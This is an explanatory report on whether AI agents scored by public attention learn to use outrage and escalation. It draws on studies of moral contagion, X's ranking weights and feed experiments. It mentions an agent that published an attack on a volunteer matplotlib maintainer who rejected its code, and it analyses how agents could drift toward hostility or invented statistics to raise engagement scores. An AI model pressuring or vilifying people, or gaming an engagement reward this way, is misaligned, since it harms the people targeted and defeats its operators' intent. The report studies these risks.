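# Will AI agents rewarded for public impact learn to use outrage and escalation?

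## What open-world agents are and what is being asked

AI agents are computer programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human supervision. Some now work in public, posting on social media, publishing articles, emailing strangers and raising money. The people who run them often judge them by the attention or results they get. A residents' group might give an agent a social media account and tell it to win attention for a campaign to replace the lead water pipes in their town. The agent could write a sober post with the latest test results and the date of the next council meeting. It could also write an angry one that names a councillor who voted against the work and accuses her of poisoning children. The instruction permits either post, but if the angry one draws more replies and the agent tends to repeat whatever draws replies, the campaign will grow angrier although nobody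 asked for that.

Whether agents will drift toward outrage and escalation depends on how they work, who responds to them and what their operators measure.

### Models, agents and rewards

The core of such an agent is a large language model, a program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to produce new text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build these models in stages. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and after each mistake an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts influence one another. A model that has learned from much of the internet can imitate both council minutes and furious comment threads.

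Later stages of training narrow this range. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on selected material, such as a few thousand examples of courteous replies to customers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, some procedure scores them, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The score, called the reward, is only a number used to adjust the model's weights, and the model need not want or enjoy it. The reward can come from human raters or from an automatic check that code runs, and it could also come from a count of likes.

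Developers turn a model into an agent by adding software that gives it memory, a web browser and other tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as one that can plan towards goals, adapt during multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. In a public campaign, most of the uncertainty is about what other people will do.

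Instructing a model to seek attention is different from rewarding it for getting attention. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, told a model to write a post about a news article "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts". A prompt like this affects what the model writes but does not change its weights. If researchers then fine-tune the model on the posts that got the most likes, likes become a reward. In a middle case, an agent may keep a file of its past posts and their like counts and consult it before writing the next one. Its behaviour can then change with the audience's response without any training.

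### What "open-world" means

The term "open-world" comes from *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), where it describes a way of testing AI systems. Most tests are benchmarks, which are large, fixed sets of tasks that software can grade. Kapoor and colleagues object that a task precise enough for software to grade can also be trained for, and that benchmarks leave out much of what makes real work messy. In an open-world evaluation, an agent attempts a long, messy, realistic task once or a few times, and people assess it by reading closely what it did.

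They offer five questions for recognising one:

- Does the test involve live users, services or platforms?
- Would the task take a person days or weeks?
- Is there only one task, or a handful?
- May humans step in when the agent meets an obstacle that has nothing to do with the ability under test?
- Does the verdict rest on a close reading of the agent's logs more than on an average score?

No single answer is decisive. Kapoor and colleagues even include an agent that played a Pokémon game in a closed environment, because it fits the pattern in other respects. But a question about outrage requires live people, so this report uses "open-world agent" more narrowly to mean an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps in real public settings, where people it does not control can respond.

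Two of their examples fit this sense well. In their first experiment, they asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and take it through Apple's review, which usually lasts several days and depends on reviewers the developer cannot direct. The other example is AI Village, a project of AI Digest. Kapoor and colleagues say it gives several agents their own computers and a shared group chat, and sets them goals such as raising money for charity or gaining subscribers on the newsletter platform Substack.

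Once strangers can respond, the agent's situation differs from a benchmark in several ways. A benchmark's designers decide in advance what counts as a good answer, but a public audience decides as it goes along and may favour something the operator would have rejected. The agent's posts also change the audience, creating a feedback loop in which the response to one post shapes the next. An angry post about the pipes may attract people who enjoy a fight and drive off those who wanted the test results, so the next post meets a different crowd. The councillor never agreed to take part in a test, and nobody can reset the town and try again, because residents will remember the first attempt.

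These features also limit what we can learn from such cases. Kapoor and colleagues point out that two runs of the same agent may differ more than runs of two different agents, so a few runs are not enough to rank agents. A success under favourable conditions does not show how an agent typically performs, and reviewers can miss important behaviour in logs that run to hundreds of millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Likewise, one agent turning on a stranger proves that agents can do this, but not how often they do. Without a comparison agent under a different reward, the case also cannot show that the reward was the cause.

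Experiments in which language models play the users, voters or customers have roughly the opposite strengths. Researchers can repeat them thousands of times and change one thing at a time, but the audience is simulated.

### Outrage and its neighbours

Studies of online hostility count quite different things, often under similar names. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, by Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, defines moral outrage in three parts. The writer is reacting to what they see as a violation of their own morals. They feel emotions such as anger, disgust or contempt. And they blame someone or something, hold them responsible or want to punish them. The definition excludes fear, sadness and pure trolling.

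Outrage, as the term is used here, can be polite, accurate and justified. For example, "The council knew about the lead for six years and told nobody, and those responsible should resign" expresses outrage in civil language and may be entirely fair. Brady and colleagues note that outrage can promote cooperation and help start collective action for social change.

Toxicity is closer to rudeness. Many researchers have measured it with Perspective API, a Google tool that scores comments for abuse. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave the discussion. The tool also gives separate scores for insults, threats and attacks on identity. "Only an idiot would read a post about pipes" is toxic but contains no moral complaint. Google will switch the tool off after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective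 API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, so researchers will then be unable to rerun older measurements on it.

Escalation is a change over time. A dispute escalates when it moves from a councillor's vote to her character, and then to a threat to publish her home address. A score for a single post cannot capture this change, so an evaluator has to follow the whole exchange.

Disinformation usually means deliberate falsehood, but experimenters often need something easier to check. El and Zou asked a second language model whether each post introduced numbers or statistics that were missing from its source material. A vicious post without figures passes this test, while a calm post fails if it adds a figure, whether invented or correct, that isn't in the source. Another check looks for charged populist phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people". This is closer to a test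 for inflammatory language, but a candidate can promise to fight for the people without accusing anyone of a wrong. None of their checks measures outrage as Brady and colleagues define it.

*When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, uses an even broader label. It counts as "harmful" any post that is toxic, manipulative or malicious, and malicious posts include attempts to steal login details. The number of harmful posts could therefore rise entirely because of fraud.

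Persuasion is a different category because it concerns the effect on the reader. Bengio and colleagues define it as the use of communication, without force, to change someone's beliefs, whether by rational argument, emotional appeal or appeal to authority. They distinguish it from manipulation, which works without the person's full awareness or understanding. Outrage can be used to persuade, but it can fail. People may share the angry post about the pipes only because they already agreed with it.

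A rise in any one of these is therefore weak evidence about the others. An agent can learn to invent statistics without learning to make people angry, and an agent that seldom insults anyone may still provoke outrage in polite language.

### Three things an agent can be rewarded for

The residents' group could score its agent by how many people notice the campaign, how many change their minds, or whether the council replaces the pipes. Anger might raise one of these scores and lower another.

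Visibility is the easiest kind of impact to count. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics in Large Language Model Agents* (2026), a study of the agent network Chirper, gives each post an engagement score by adding up its likes, views and comments. A comment that calls the post a disgrace adds as much to the score as one that offers to volunteer. A platform may also weight each kind of reaction differently in the ranking system that determines who sees the post next. An agent rewarded for visibility can therefore gain from people who dislike what it wrote.

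Persuasion takes more work to measure, since someone has to know what people thought beforehand or compare them with similar people who never saw the post. An agent rewarded for persuasion gets nothing for a furious reply unless the person who wrote it has also moved toward the agent's position. It also gets no reward for making supporters angrier, and it loses reward when a post pushes an opponent further away. Some experiments measure something between visibility and persuasion. El and Zou's simulated voters read two campaign statements and picked a candidate. Their choices show which statement they preferred, but not whether it changed their minds.

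Task success depends on whether the job got done. For the iPhone app, Kapoor and colleagues' main criterion was whether it was published. In such cases, one person or a small group often decides, and insulting them seems a poor way to win them over. But an agent may still try to pressure them. One agent published an attack on a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library, who had rejected its code.

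Any of the three can also be a means to another. An agent whose operators score it only on donations still needs potential donors to see its appeal, so it may pursue visibility to raise money. The reward doesn't specify which intermediate goals the agent pursues to increase its final score.

### What would have to be true

For an agent on a social platform to learn that outrage pays, six conditions have to hold together.

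1. **The audience responds to outrage.** People must like, share, answer or donate more when a post is angry. If residents scroll past the attack on the councillor, there is nothing to learn from it.
2. **The platform spreads it.** The ranking system must turn that response into further reach, or at least must not bury the post. Moderators can break this link by removing it.
3. **The response reaches the agent as a signal.** The counts have to enter its training, its memory or its next prompt. An agent that posts and never sees what happened cannot adjust to it.
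4. **The signal changes behaviour.** Public response is noisy. If a post did well because a famous person happened to share it, training may reinforce its tone, its length or the hour at which it appeared.
5. **No other tactic pays better.** Jokes, useful facts, flattery and made-up statistics all compete with anger. Outrage has to beat every one of them that the agent is able to try.
6. **Training against hostility does not outweigh it.** Developers also train models to avoid abuse. Suppose angry posts earn 12 points on average and sober ones 10. A penalty of 3 points for hostility leaves the sober post ahead, while a penalty of 1 point does not.

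The chain breaks if any condition fails, so strong evidence for one condition cannot make up for missing evidence on another. Many experiments test only some of the conditions. For instance, when a simulated audience's choices go straight into the training process, no ranking system is involved, so the experiment does not test the second condition.

An angry agent also doesn't prove that the chain is complete. Its operator may have asked for anger, or the model may be imitating quarrels from its pre-training text. Better evidence would be an agent that grows more hostile as hostility brings more reward, while an otherwise identical agent that gets no extra reward for hostility stays calm. The next sections cover the conditions in turn, starting with the audience.

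## How audiences respond to outrage

Psychologists have studied how audiences respond to outrage mostly by counting words in large collections of real posts and checking which posts people shared most. People usually share hostile posts more, but the difference is often small, researchers dispute its reliability, and it reverses on some subjects.

### How much more people share

Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, collected 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, three subjects that divide Americans. Using existing dictionaries, they counted the words in each tweet that were listed as both moral and emotional, such as "hate". After adjusting for the tweeter's follower count and a few other influences on sharing, they found that each additional moral-emotional word was associated with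 about 20% more retweets, an effect they called moral contagion.

In their model, each such word multiplies a tweet's expected retweets by 1.2, so a tweet with three would get about 73% more retweets than an otherwise similar tweet with none (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). But at least 70% of the tweets on each subject got no retweets. If an author can expect half a retweet, a 20% increase adds only a tenth of a retweet, which is hard to notice.

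In tweets about guns and climate change, the words also helped a tweet spread more among people who shared the author's politics than among those who did not. An angry post about the lead pipes might therefore spread quickly among residents who already blame the council but reach few others.

Naming an opponent seems to matter more than emotional wording. *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, 2021) analyzed 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets from American news outlets and members of Congress, most of them from the years before the 2020 election. Each word referring to the other political side, such as a politician's name or a label like "leftist", was associated with about 67% more shares. The figure was 41% for news outlets and 99% for members of Congress. Words about the poster's own side had no reliable association with shares,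 and each moral-emotional word was associated with only about 10% more, half the earlier estimate.

Each word about the other side was also associated with more than twice as many "angry" reactions on Facebook, and with more laughing reactions, so some of the appeal may be mockery. But a post can name an opponent without attacking anyone. One of the most shared posts from the liberal outlets announced that President Trump had been impeached. The 67% figure therefore covers both hostile posts and ordinary news about opponents. It also comes from well-known accounts with partisan followers, which a new agent would not have.

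### Whether anger is the cause

All of these figures are correlations. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) argued in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks* that it is easy to find untrustworthy correlations in data this noisy. They repeated the 2017 analysis on the original tweets and got the same result. They then applied it to six other collections of tweets, on subjects that included COVID-19, the #MeToo movement and Brexit. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of the six. Those two were also the only ones with enough information to add the original study's control variables, and adding them reduced the COVID-19 effect from 15% to a statistically insignificant 1%.

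To show how easily such patterns arise, the researchers tested a deliberately absurd theory that people share tweets containing the letters X, Y and Z. The count of these letters predicted more sharing in four of the six collections. In five of the six, it predicted sharing better than the count of moral-emotional words did on its own.

Some of the six were weak tests. Two collections had fewer than 6,000 tweets, and a third included only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it could not show how popular tweets differ from ignored ones. But the #MeToo collection had about 151,000 tweets and also showed no moral contagion.

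In *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, Brady, Rathje and colleagues replied with a new test on 849,266 messages and a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. They again found a positive link on average. They had registered the new test in advance, so they could not choose a favourable method after seeing the results. This answers the complaint about flexible methods but leaves the question of cause open, because people may write angrily about events that would be widely shared anyway.

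In *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live*, Yu, Chen and Wang (2026) compared posts by the same influencers on Weibo, a Chinese platform similar to Twitter. Their software flagged 134 of 3,240 posts for "rhetorical distortion". After adjusting for length, the flagged posts got about 20% more reposts and 22% more likes than the same account's other posts. Comparing posts within each account rules out the explanation that popular accounts happen to write more dramatically.

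But the flag marks exaggeration, not outrage. It covers inflated importance, attempts to frighten the reader, claims to inside knowledge, emotionally loaded wording and urgency labels such as "breaking". Inflated importance was the most common of these on Weibo. Yu and colleagues found that the software often flagged factual news reports because they contained Chinese words for "historic". A major event could explain both the word and the reposts, so the 20% may partly reflect the news itself. Yu and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory.

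Experiments give better evidence about cause. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid posts and comments from a randomly chosen group if a language classifier estimated that at least three in ten people would call them toxic. This removed about 7% of what the group would have seen and cut the average toxicity of what remained by 73%.

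People who saw less toxicity used the platforms less. Their time on Facebook fell by 9%, or about 1.3 minutes a day, and their time on YouTube fell by 7%. Twitter had the most toxic content, but time spent there did not change significantly, though people opened it less often. A combined index of engagement across the three sites fell by 0.054 standard deviations, which is small compared with the ordinary differences between users. Participants spent more time on other sites, such as Reddit. The toxicity of their own posts also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, so hostility seems to spread from people's feeds into their own writing.

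Curiosity may explain part of the effect. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. Some may have disliked the experience, since participants asked for somewhat more money to read further hateful posts than to read similar neutral ones, though the evidence for this difference was only suggestive. They did not mind profanity in the same way. People may therefore click on things they would prefer not to see, and an agent that counts clicks cannot distinguish those clicks from clicks on things people want to see.

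Toxic posts may also hold attention because they come from people the reader knows or agrees with. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) studied 664 users and hid toxic posts from some of them. Those users became lonelier and had more symptoms of anxiety and depression. When the researchers could identify the politics of a hidden post, it usually matched the user's own.

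These experiments show that hostile content can keep people on a platform, but not how much its author gains. A reader may spend ten minutes on an ugly argument without sharing the post that started it. The experiments also tested toxicity, which is not the same as outrage.

### Where outrage does not pay

The effect of moral-emotional language on sharing depends heavily on the subject. Brady and colleagues separated positive words from negative ones for their three American subjects. In *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events*, Li, Wang and Cao (2025) analysed 189,872 Weibo posts about 105 controversies and compared three kinds of dispute. The table shows how sharing changed as posts contained more moral-emotional words.

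| Platform and subject | Moral-emotional words counted | Change in sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, climate change | Negative | +31% |
| Twitter, gun control | Negative | +19% |
| Twitter, same-sex marriage | Negative | −13% |
| Twitter, same-sex marriage | Positive | +92% |
| Weibo, conduct of individual officials | All | +34% |
| Weibo, education policy | All | +4% |
| Weibo, gender-based violence | All | −16% |

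The sizes of the effects can't be compared directly, because the Twitter figures are for each extra word, while Li and colleagues measured words per 100 characters. The changes in the direction of the effect are more informative. When the researchers collected the tweets about same-sex marriage, most people posting about it were celebrating, often with the hashtag #lovewins, and joy spread among them while anger did not.

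Li and colleagues explain the Weibo differences by whom people blame. When an individual official has behaved badly, people feel anger, and angry language is fitting. When a system of rules is at fault, they are more likely to feel sympathy for those affected. If this is right, a post that blames one councillor for the lead pipes would gain more from angry wording than a post that blames decades of low investment. But Chinese moderation could also explain the differences. Li and colleagues note that it is more likely to restrict criticism of whole systems than of individuals, because criticism of systems could lead to collective protest.

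The effect of moral-emotional language also depends on who is posting. On Weibo, ordinary accounts gained the most reposts from it, while accounts with a verification badge gained few or even lost some. Li and colleagues suggest that readers expect restraint from official sources and trust them less when they sound emotional. An agent posting in the council's name might therefore lose shares by using the same words that help an agent posting for residents.

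An audience's mood can also change within days. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (2025) examines posts by partisan American accounts around two events of July 2024, the attempted assassination of Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race. Hostility toward the other side was ordinarily the best predictor of engagement for both parties. Immediately after a shock to a party's own leadership, expressions of solidarity became significantly more predictive, so an agent that had learned its style before these events would have had to adapt.

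Outside politics, positive material often does well. Rathje and colleagues cite earlier research that found more positivity in the *New York Times*'s most-emailed articles and in popular articles about science. They suggest that people share things partly to look good to others. Attacking the other side may make someone look good in a partisan quarrel, but it probably wouldn't among colleagues or gardeners.

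### How people learn from likes

Even a small advantage could matter if people change their behavior in response. The 2021 study by Brady and colleagues, the source of the three-part definition of outrage used earlier, tested whether they do. It covered 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 Twitter users. About half of the users had tweeted about the confirmation hearings of Brett Kavanaugh, a nominee to the US Supreme Court. The rest, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about the forcible removal of a passenger from an overbooked United Airlines flight.

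The researchers used 26,000 hand-labelled tweets to train software to recognise outrage. They then checked whether the likes and shares a user received for outrage on one day predicted how much outrage that user expressed on their next day of tweeting. They controlled for how much the user tweeted, their number of followers, their outrage over the past week and the amount of feedback their other tweets received.

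Likes and shares on outraged tweets predicted slightly more outrage later. If a user who normally got 5 likes and shares per tweet got 10 for an outraged one, the model predicted 2–3% more outrage the next day. Users with a longer history on Twitter responded less to this feedback, perhaps because they had already settled into a style.

An unusually good reception compared with the previous week predicted more outrage in both groups, but an unusually poor one predicted less outrage only in the Kavanaugh group. Brady and colleagues suggest that users easily notice likes but tend to overlook their absence. An agent that reads a like count would not have this difficulty, so it might learn from failure more readily than people do.

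Users in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage, regardless of their own views, but feedback changed their behaviour less. The researchers attribute this to norm learning, in which people copy what others around them do. Someone whose feed is already full of outrage can see what is normal there by scrolling, so they have less to learn from likes. People who express more outrage may also choose more extreme networks to begin with.

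To test cause and effect, Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 participants each. The participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from an invented social network. Some saw nine tweets that expressed outrage among the 12, and others saw only neutral tweets. Then, 30 times, they chose which of two tweets to post and saw how many likes it received. Their task was to collect as many likes as possible.

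In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average for everyone, and both groups chose them more often as the rounds went by. People who had seen the outraged feed favoured outrage by nearly five to one in their first choice, and then changed less than the other group. In the second experiment, people who had seen the neutral feed got more likes for neutral tweets and learned to choose them. The same learning process can therefore make people calmer when calmer tweets earn more likes.

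People also overestimate how angry others are on social media. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, asked Twitter users how outraged they felt about what they had just written, and asked other people to judge the writers' outrage from the text. Readers consistently saw more outrage than the writers reported, especially readers who spent more time following politics on social media. In further experiments, overestimating the outrage in individual posts led participants to overestimate the anger of whole groups and to think hostility was more normal than it was.

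This complicates the earlier results, because software trained on readers' labels detects the outrage readers perceive, which may be more than the author felt. Perceived outrage may be the right measure for predicting shares, since readers do the sharing. But anyone who judges a community's taste by its angriest-looking posts is likely to overestimate its appetite for anger, and an agent could make the same mistake.

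Likes influence how often people post, too. Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on forums about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. They compared posting to the behaviour of an animal that presses a lever for food. In their model, each user decides how long to wait before posting again:

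1. Posting again quickly takes more effort, while waiting means going without new likes.
2. When likes have been plentiful, waiting costs more, so the user posts sooner.
3. After each post, the user compares the likes received with what they expected, after allowing for these costs, and adjusts both the expectation and the next waiting time.

For about 70% of the Instagram users, this model fitted the timing of posts better than one in which likes had no effect. In an experiment with 176 people, changing the rate of likes also changed how soon people posted.

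The model explains when people post but not what they write. Still, learning when to post and learning what to write could reinforce each other. If outrage earns more likes, the people who express it will post more often, and the average post on a platform could become angrier even if no user changed their style.

### What an agent would face

Suppose the residents' group tells its agent to get as many shares as it can. Many residents already blame the council, so an angry post would probably do somewhat better than a sober one. A reasonable guess for the average advantage is 10–20%, although the studies behind it measured moral-emotional words or exaggeration rather than outrage itself. The agent might gain more by attacking a well-known politician to a partisan audience. If the council had just agreed to replace the pipes and the town was celebrating, an angry post could get fewer shares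 than a sober one.

An advantage of this size is hard to detect from a single account, because a few posts get a great many shares and most get none. Yu and colleagues found their 20% difference by pooling 69 Weibo accounts, which averaged about two flagged posts each. Most of those influencers could not have discovered it from their own records. An agent that tried hundreds of versions of a post would have a better chance of detecting it, as would a developer who trained a model on results from many accounts.

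The choice of metric also matters, because an agent rewarded for replies could benefit from other people's anger without writing anything angry itself. Yu and colleagues compared influencers' posts on X with the top five replies to each. After they cut the replies to the length of the original post, 13% of the sets of replies contained emotionally loaded language, compared with 4% of the posts. BBC News's posts were almost entirely neutral but still attracted some of the most heated replies. However, X's ranking system had selected the top five replies, so they may be more heated than the average reply.

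## How ranking systems turn angry replies into reach

On most large platforms, software chooses which posts each user sees by predicting how that user will react. An angry reply counts as a reaction, so a post that people argue with can reach more users than one they quietly approve of. Whether it does depends partly on how much weight the platform gives each kind of reaction.

### How a feed is ranked

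X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, including the numbers that drive it. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the version released in August 2026, describes what happens when a user opens the "For You" feed:

1. The system gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. For each post, a model makes about 60 predictions about this particular user, such as the chance that they will like it, reply to it or mute its author.
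3. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, a number that X has set for that action, and adds up the results.
4. It adjusts the total. For example, it cuts the scores of strangers' posts by 25%, and marks down an author's second and third posts in the same batch.
5. It sorts the posts by score, removes any that fail its visibility rules and shows the user about 35.

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. Suppose the residents' group's agent has drafted two posts about the lead pipes. Post A gives the test results, and a typical user has a 10% chance of liking it and a 0.5% chance of replying. Post B attacks the councillor, and the chances are 4% for a like and 2% for a reply. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10, the scores are:

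- Post A: 0.10 × 1 + 0.005 × 10 = 0.15
- Post B: 0.04 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.24

The attack ranks higher. If readers behave the same way but the platform lowers the reply weight to 2, post A (the test results) scores 0.11 and post B (the attack) scores 0.08, so the test results rank higher. With the same reader behavior and a reply weight of 4, the posts tie.

This formula takes no account of what a reply contains, so the councillor's defenders can help to spread the attack on her.

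Angry replies increase reach indirectly. The formula applies its weights to predictions rather than counts, so, as JOPR points out, a reply that someone has already written adds nothing to the post's score. But the model bases its predictions on users' past behavior. If a resident often argues with posts about the council, the model will predict a higher chance that they will reply to the next one and will rank that post higher in their feed.

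A higher score also doesn't increase reach proportionately. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four. According to an analysis published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, this shouldn't be read as two to four times the audience, because the effect depends on the user, the tweet and how people respond to it.

### What X's weights favour

*X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's guide to the August code, lists the weights. These are the most relevant ones:

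| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 |
| Copy the link to share it | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

A reply has ten times the weight of a like, as in the first version of the invented example. In 2023 the ratio was 27 to 1, according to figures in Partridge's *How the X (Twitter) algorithm works*. A reply that the tweet's author engaged with had 150 times the weight of a like, so an author could gain reach by keeping an argument going.

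The large negative weights count against angry posts. With X's August weights, post A scores 0.075 and post B, the attack, scores 0.12, a lead of 0.045. But an angry post probably annoys more people. If post B raises the chance that a user marks it "not interested" by slightly more than one in 1,000, it loses its lead. An extra one-in-5,000 chance of a report has the same effect. These sums leave out dozens of other predictions, but they suggest that X's formula favours posts people argue with over posts people want to get rid of, so an agent might do best by provoking people who enjoy arguing.

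X's rules also treat insults differently from other kinds of anger. Mick, a user who read the code as it stood in early December 2026, says in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that once X labels a post as insulting someone, it stops showing the post in the For You feeds of people who don't follow its author. An agent that learned from reach on X might therefore write less toxic posts that express just as much outrage.

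A new agent would get a chance to find out what works. JOPR describes a feature that can lift one little-seen post by a small account to about fifteenth place in a user's feed. Without such a feature, an account with no followers could post for weeks and learn almost nothing about its audience.

### Whether angry posts rise

Researchers can't tell from published weights what the model predicts for real posts, so they have to look at real feeds. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of whether ranking favours anger. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the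 accounts each user followed. Each user then judged both sets, mixed in random order.

Twitter's ranking selected tweets that were angrier, sadder and more anxious than those in the chronological feed. Among political tweets, 62% of the ranked ones expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones, and 46% expressed hostility toward political opponents, compared with 38%. Users felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked tweets.

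The comparison addresses a weakness in older research on moral contagion, which could not separate the effect of ranking from people's choices about whom to follow. The chronological feed reflects those choices, and the ranked feed was even angrier. But the study doesn't show how much reach an author gains by rewriting a calm post as an angry one, because the ranking may have favoured major political rows, which attract both replies and angry writing.

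Users did not particularly want the angrier material. They rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the chronological ones overall, but they rated the ranked political tweets lower. Milli and colleagues therefore built a third feed from the same tweets by asking users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one and keeping the ten each user wanted most. This feed contained less anger and less partisan hostility than Twitter's ranked feed.

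But almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before. If X ranked posts by what people say they want, an agent that attacked the councillor would probably lose reach among her supporters but keep it among her critics. The researchers got better results when they broke ties between tweets a user had rated equally by favoring the less hostile ones. This greatly reduced hostile content without filling the feed with the user's own side. They had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter for engagement, so a platform with thousands of candidates might get different results.

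### The role of replies

Replies are a likely reason for the gap between what people want and what they see. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They asked users about their values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed. Among posts from accounts the users followed, they then checked which ones X had moved into the For You feed.

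People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The correlation between a user's own values and those in the posts available from those accounts averaged 0.30. But the correlation with the values that X's ranking amplified was −0.15, so the ranking tended to favour posts that clashed with what users said they cared about. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study it disappeared for Republicans.

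The researchers found that users liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched much less well, and Democrats replied slightly more often to posts that conflicted with their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of the interactions, but Epstein and colleagues note that X had weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like.

Replies could supply much of the total score even though they made up only 6.8% of interactions. For a rough estimate, suppose that the other 93.2% were all likes and that X's model predicted each action about as often as it occurred. If a reply counted 27 times as much as a like, replies would supply about two-thirds of the score. At the August 2026 ratio of 10, they would supply about 42%.

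A feedback loop could form if a user replies to a post they object to, X's model learns that they reply to such posts, and the user then sees more of them. Epstein and colleagues present this as a possible explanation that still needs a causal test. They have little evidence on individual behaviour, only 961 labelled interactions from 149 people. They also measured values rather than anger, and a post can offend someone's values without being angry. The ranking most strongly amplified values such as obeying rules, security and tradition.

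An account from X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, fits this explanation. In a statement quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor" and that X had known angry replies were causing people to see more of it. Bier said that X gave the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts in July 2026, and that this cut ragebait about tenfold.

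This is the company's account of its own product, and Bier did not explain how X measured ragebait. The published code also shows a smaller change than the statement implies. According to JOPR, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large, not 15 times. The bonus applies only to original posts, and only when the poster and the user follow each other.

The change could still have had a large effect. Places near the top of a feed are limited, so when X moves friends' conversations up, strangers' provocations move down even if their scores stay the same. This would reduce the reach of an agent that relied on provoking strangers, since few people would follow it back.

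### What ranking does to readers

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether ranking that spreads hostility also makes people more hostile. These results are more relevant to an agent rewarded for persuasion than to one rewarded for views.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that changed the feeds of X users during the 2024 US election campaign. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. For a week, a browser extension moved these posts down in some people's feeds and added more of them to others'. In total, 1,256 people completed the study.

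Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) before and after the experiment. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended about 2.1 degrees warmer than a comparison group, and people who saw more ended about 2.5 degrees colder. Seeing more of these posts also made people angrier and sadder while they scrolled, but these feelings had faded by the final survey.

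The results on engagement matter more for an agent that seeks attention. Neither change significantly affected how often people liked or shared posts, or how long they spent on X. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. If this holds generally, an agent could gain attention by writing about the council's politics, and attacking people would not gain it any more. The comparison was exploratory, though, and many of the moderate posts may have come from popular accounts.

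Studies of whole feeds have found less effect on hostility. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. People used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no change in polarization or political attitudes.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for the missing effect on attitudes. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Unlike the Meta researchers, they could test the effect of switching in both directions, because about a quarter of their participants already used the chronological feed.

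Turning on the ranked feed increased engagement and moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by about 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index. Turning it off had no detectable effect, although three times as many people took part in that part of the experiment. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference partly to whom people follow. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and users kept following those activists after leaving the feed. An experiment that only turns ranking off would miss any influence that had already occurred.

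But this does not explain why Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in how people felt about the two parties, whether ranking was turned on or off. Their result may differ from Piccardi and colleagues' because switching feeds changes many things at once, including how much news and entertainment people see, while Piccardi and colleagues moved only the hostile posts.

For an agent rewarded for views, the effect on whom people follow may matter most, because followers can keep seeing its posts after the platform stops promoting them.

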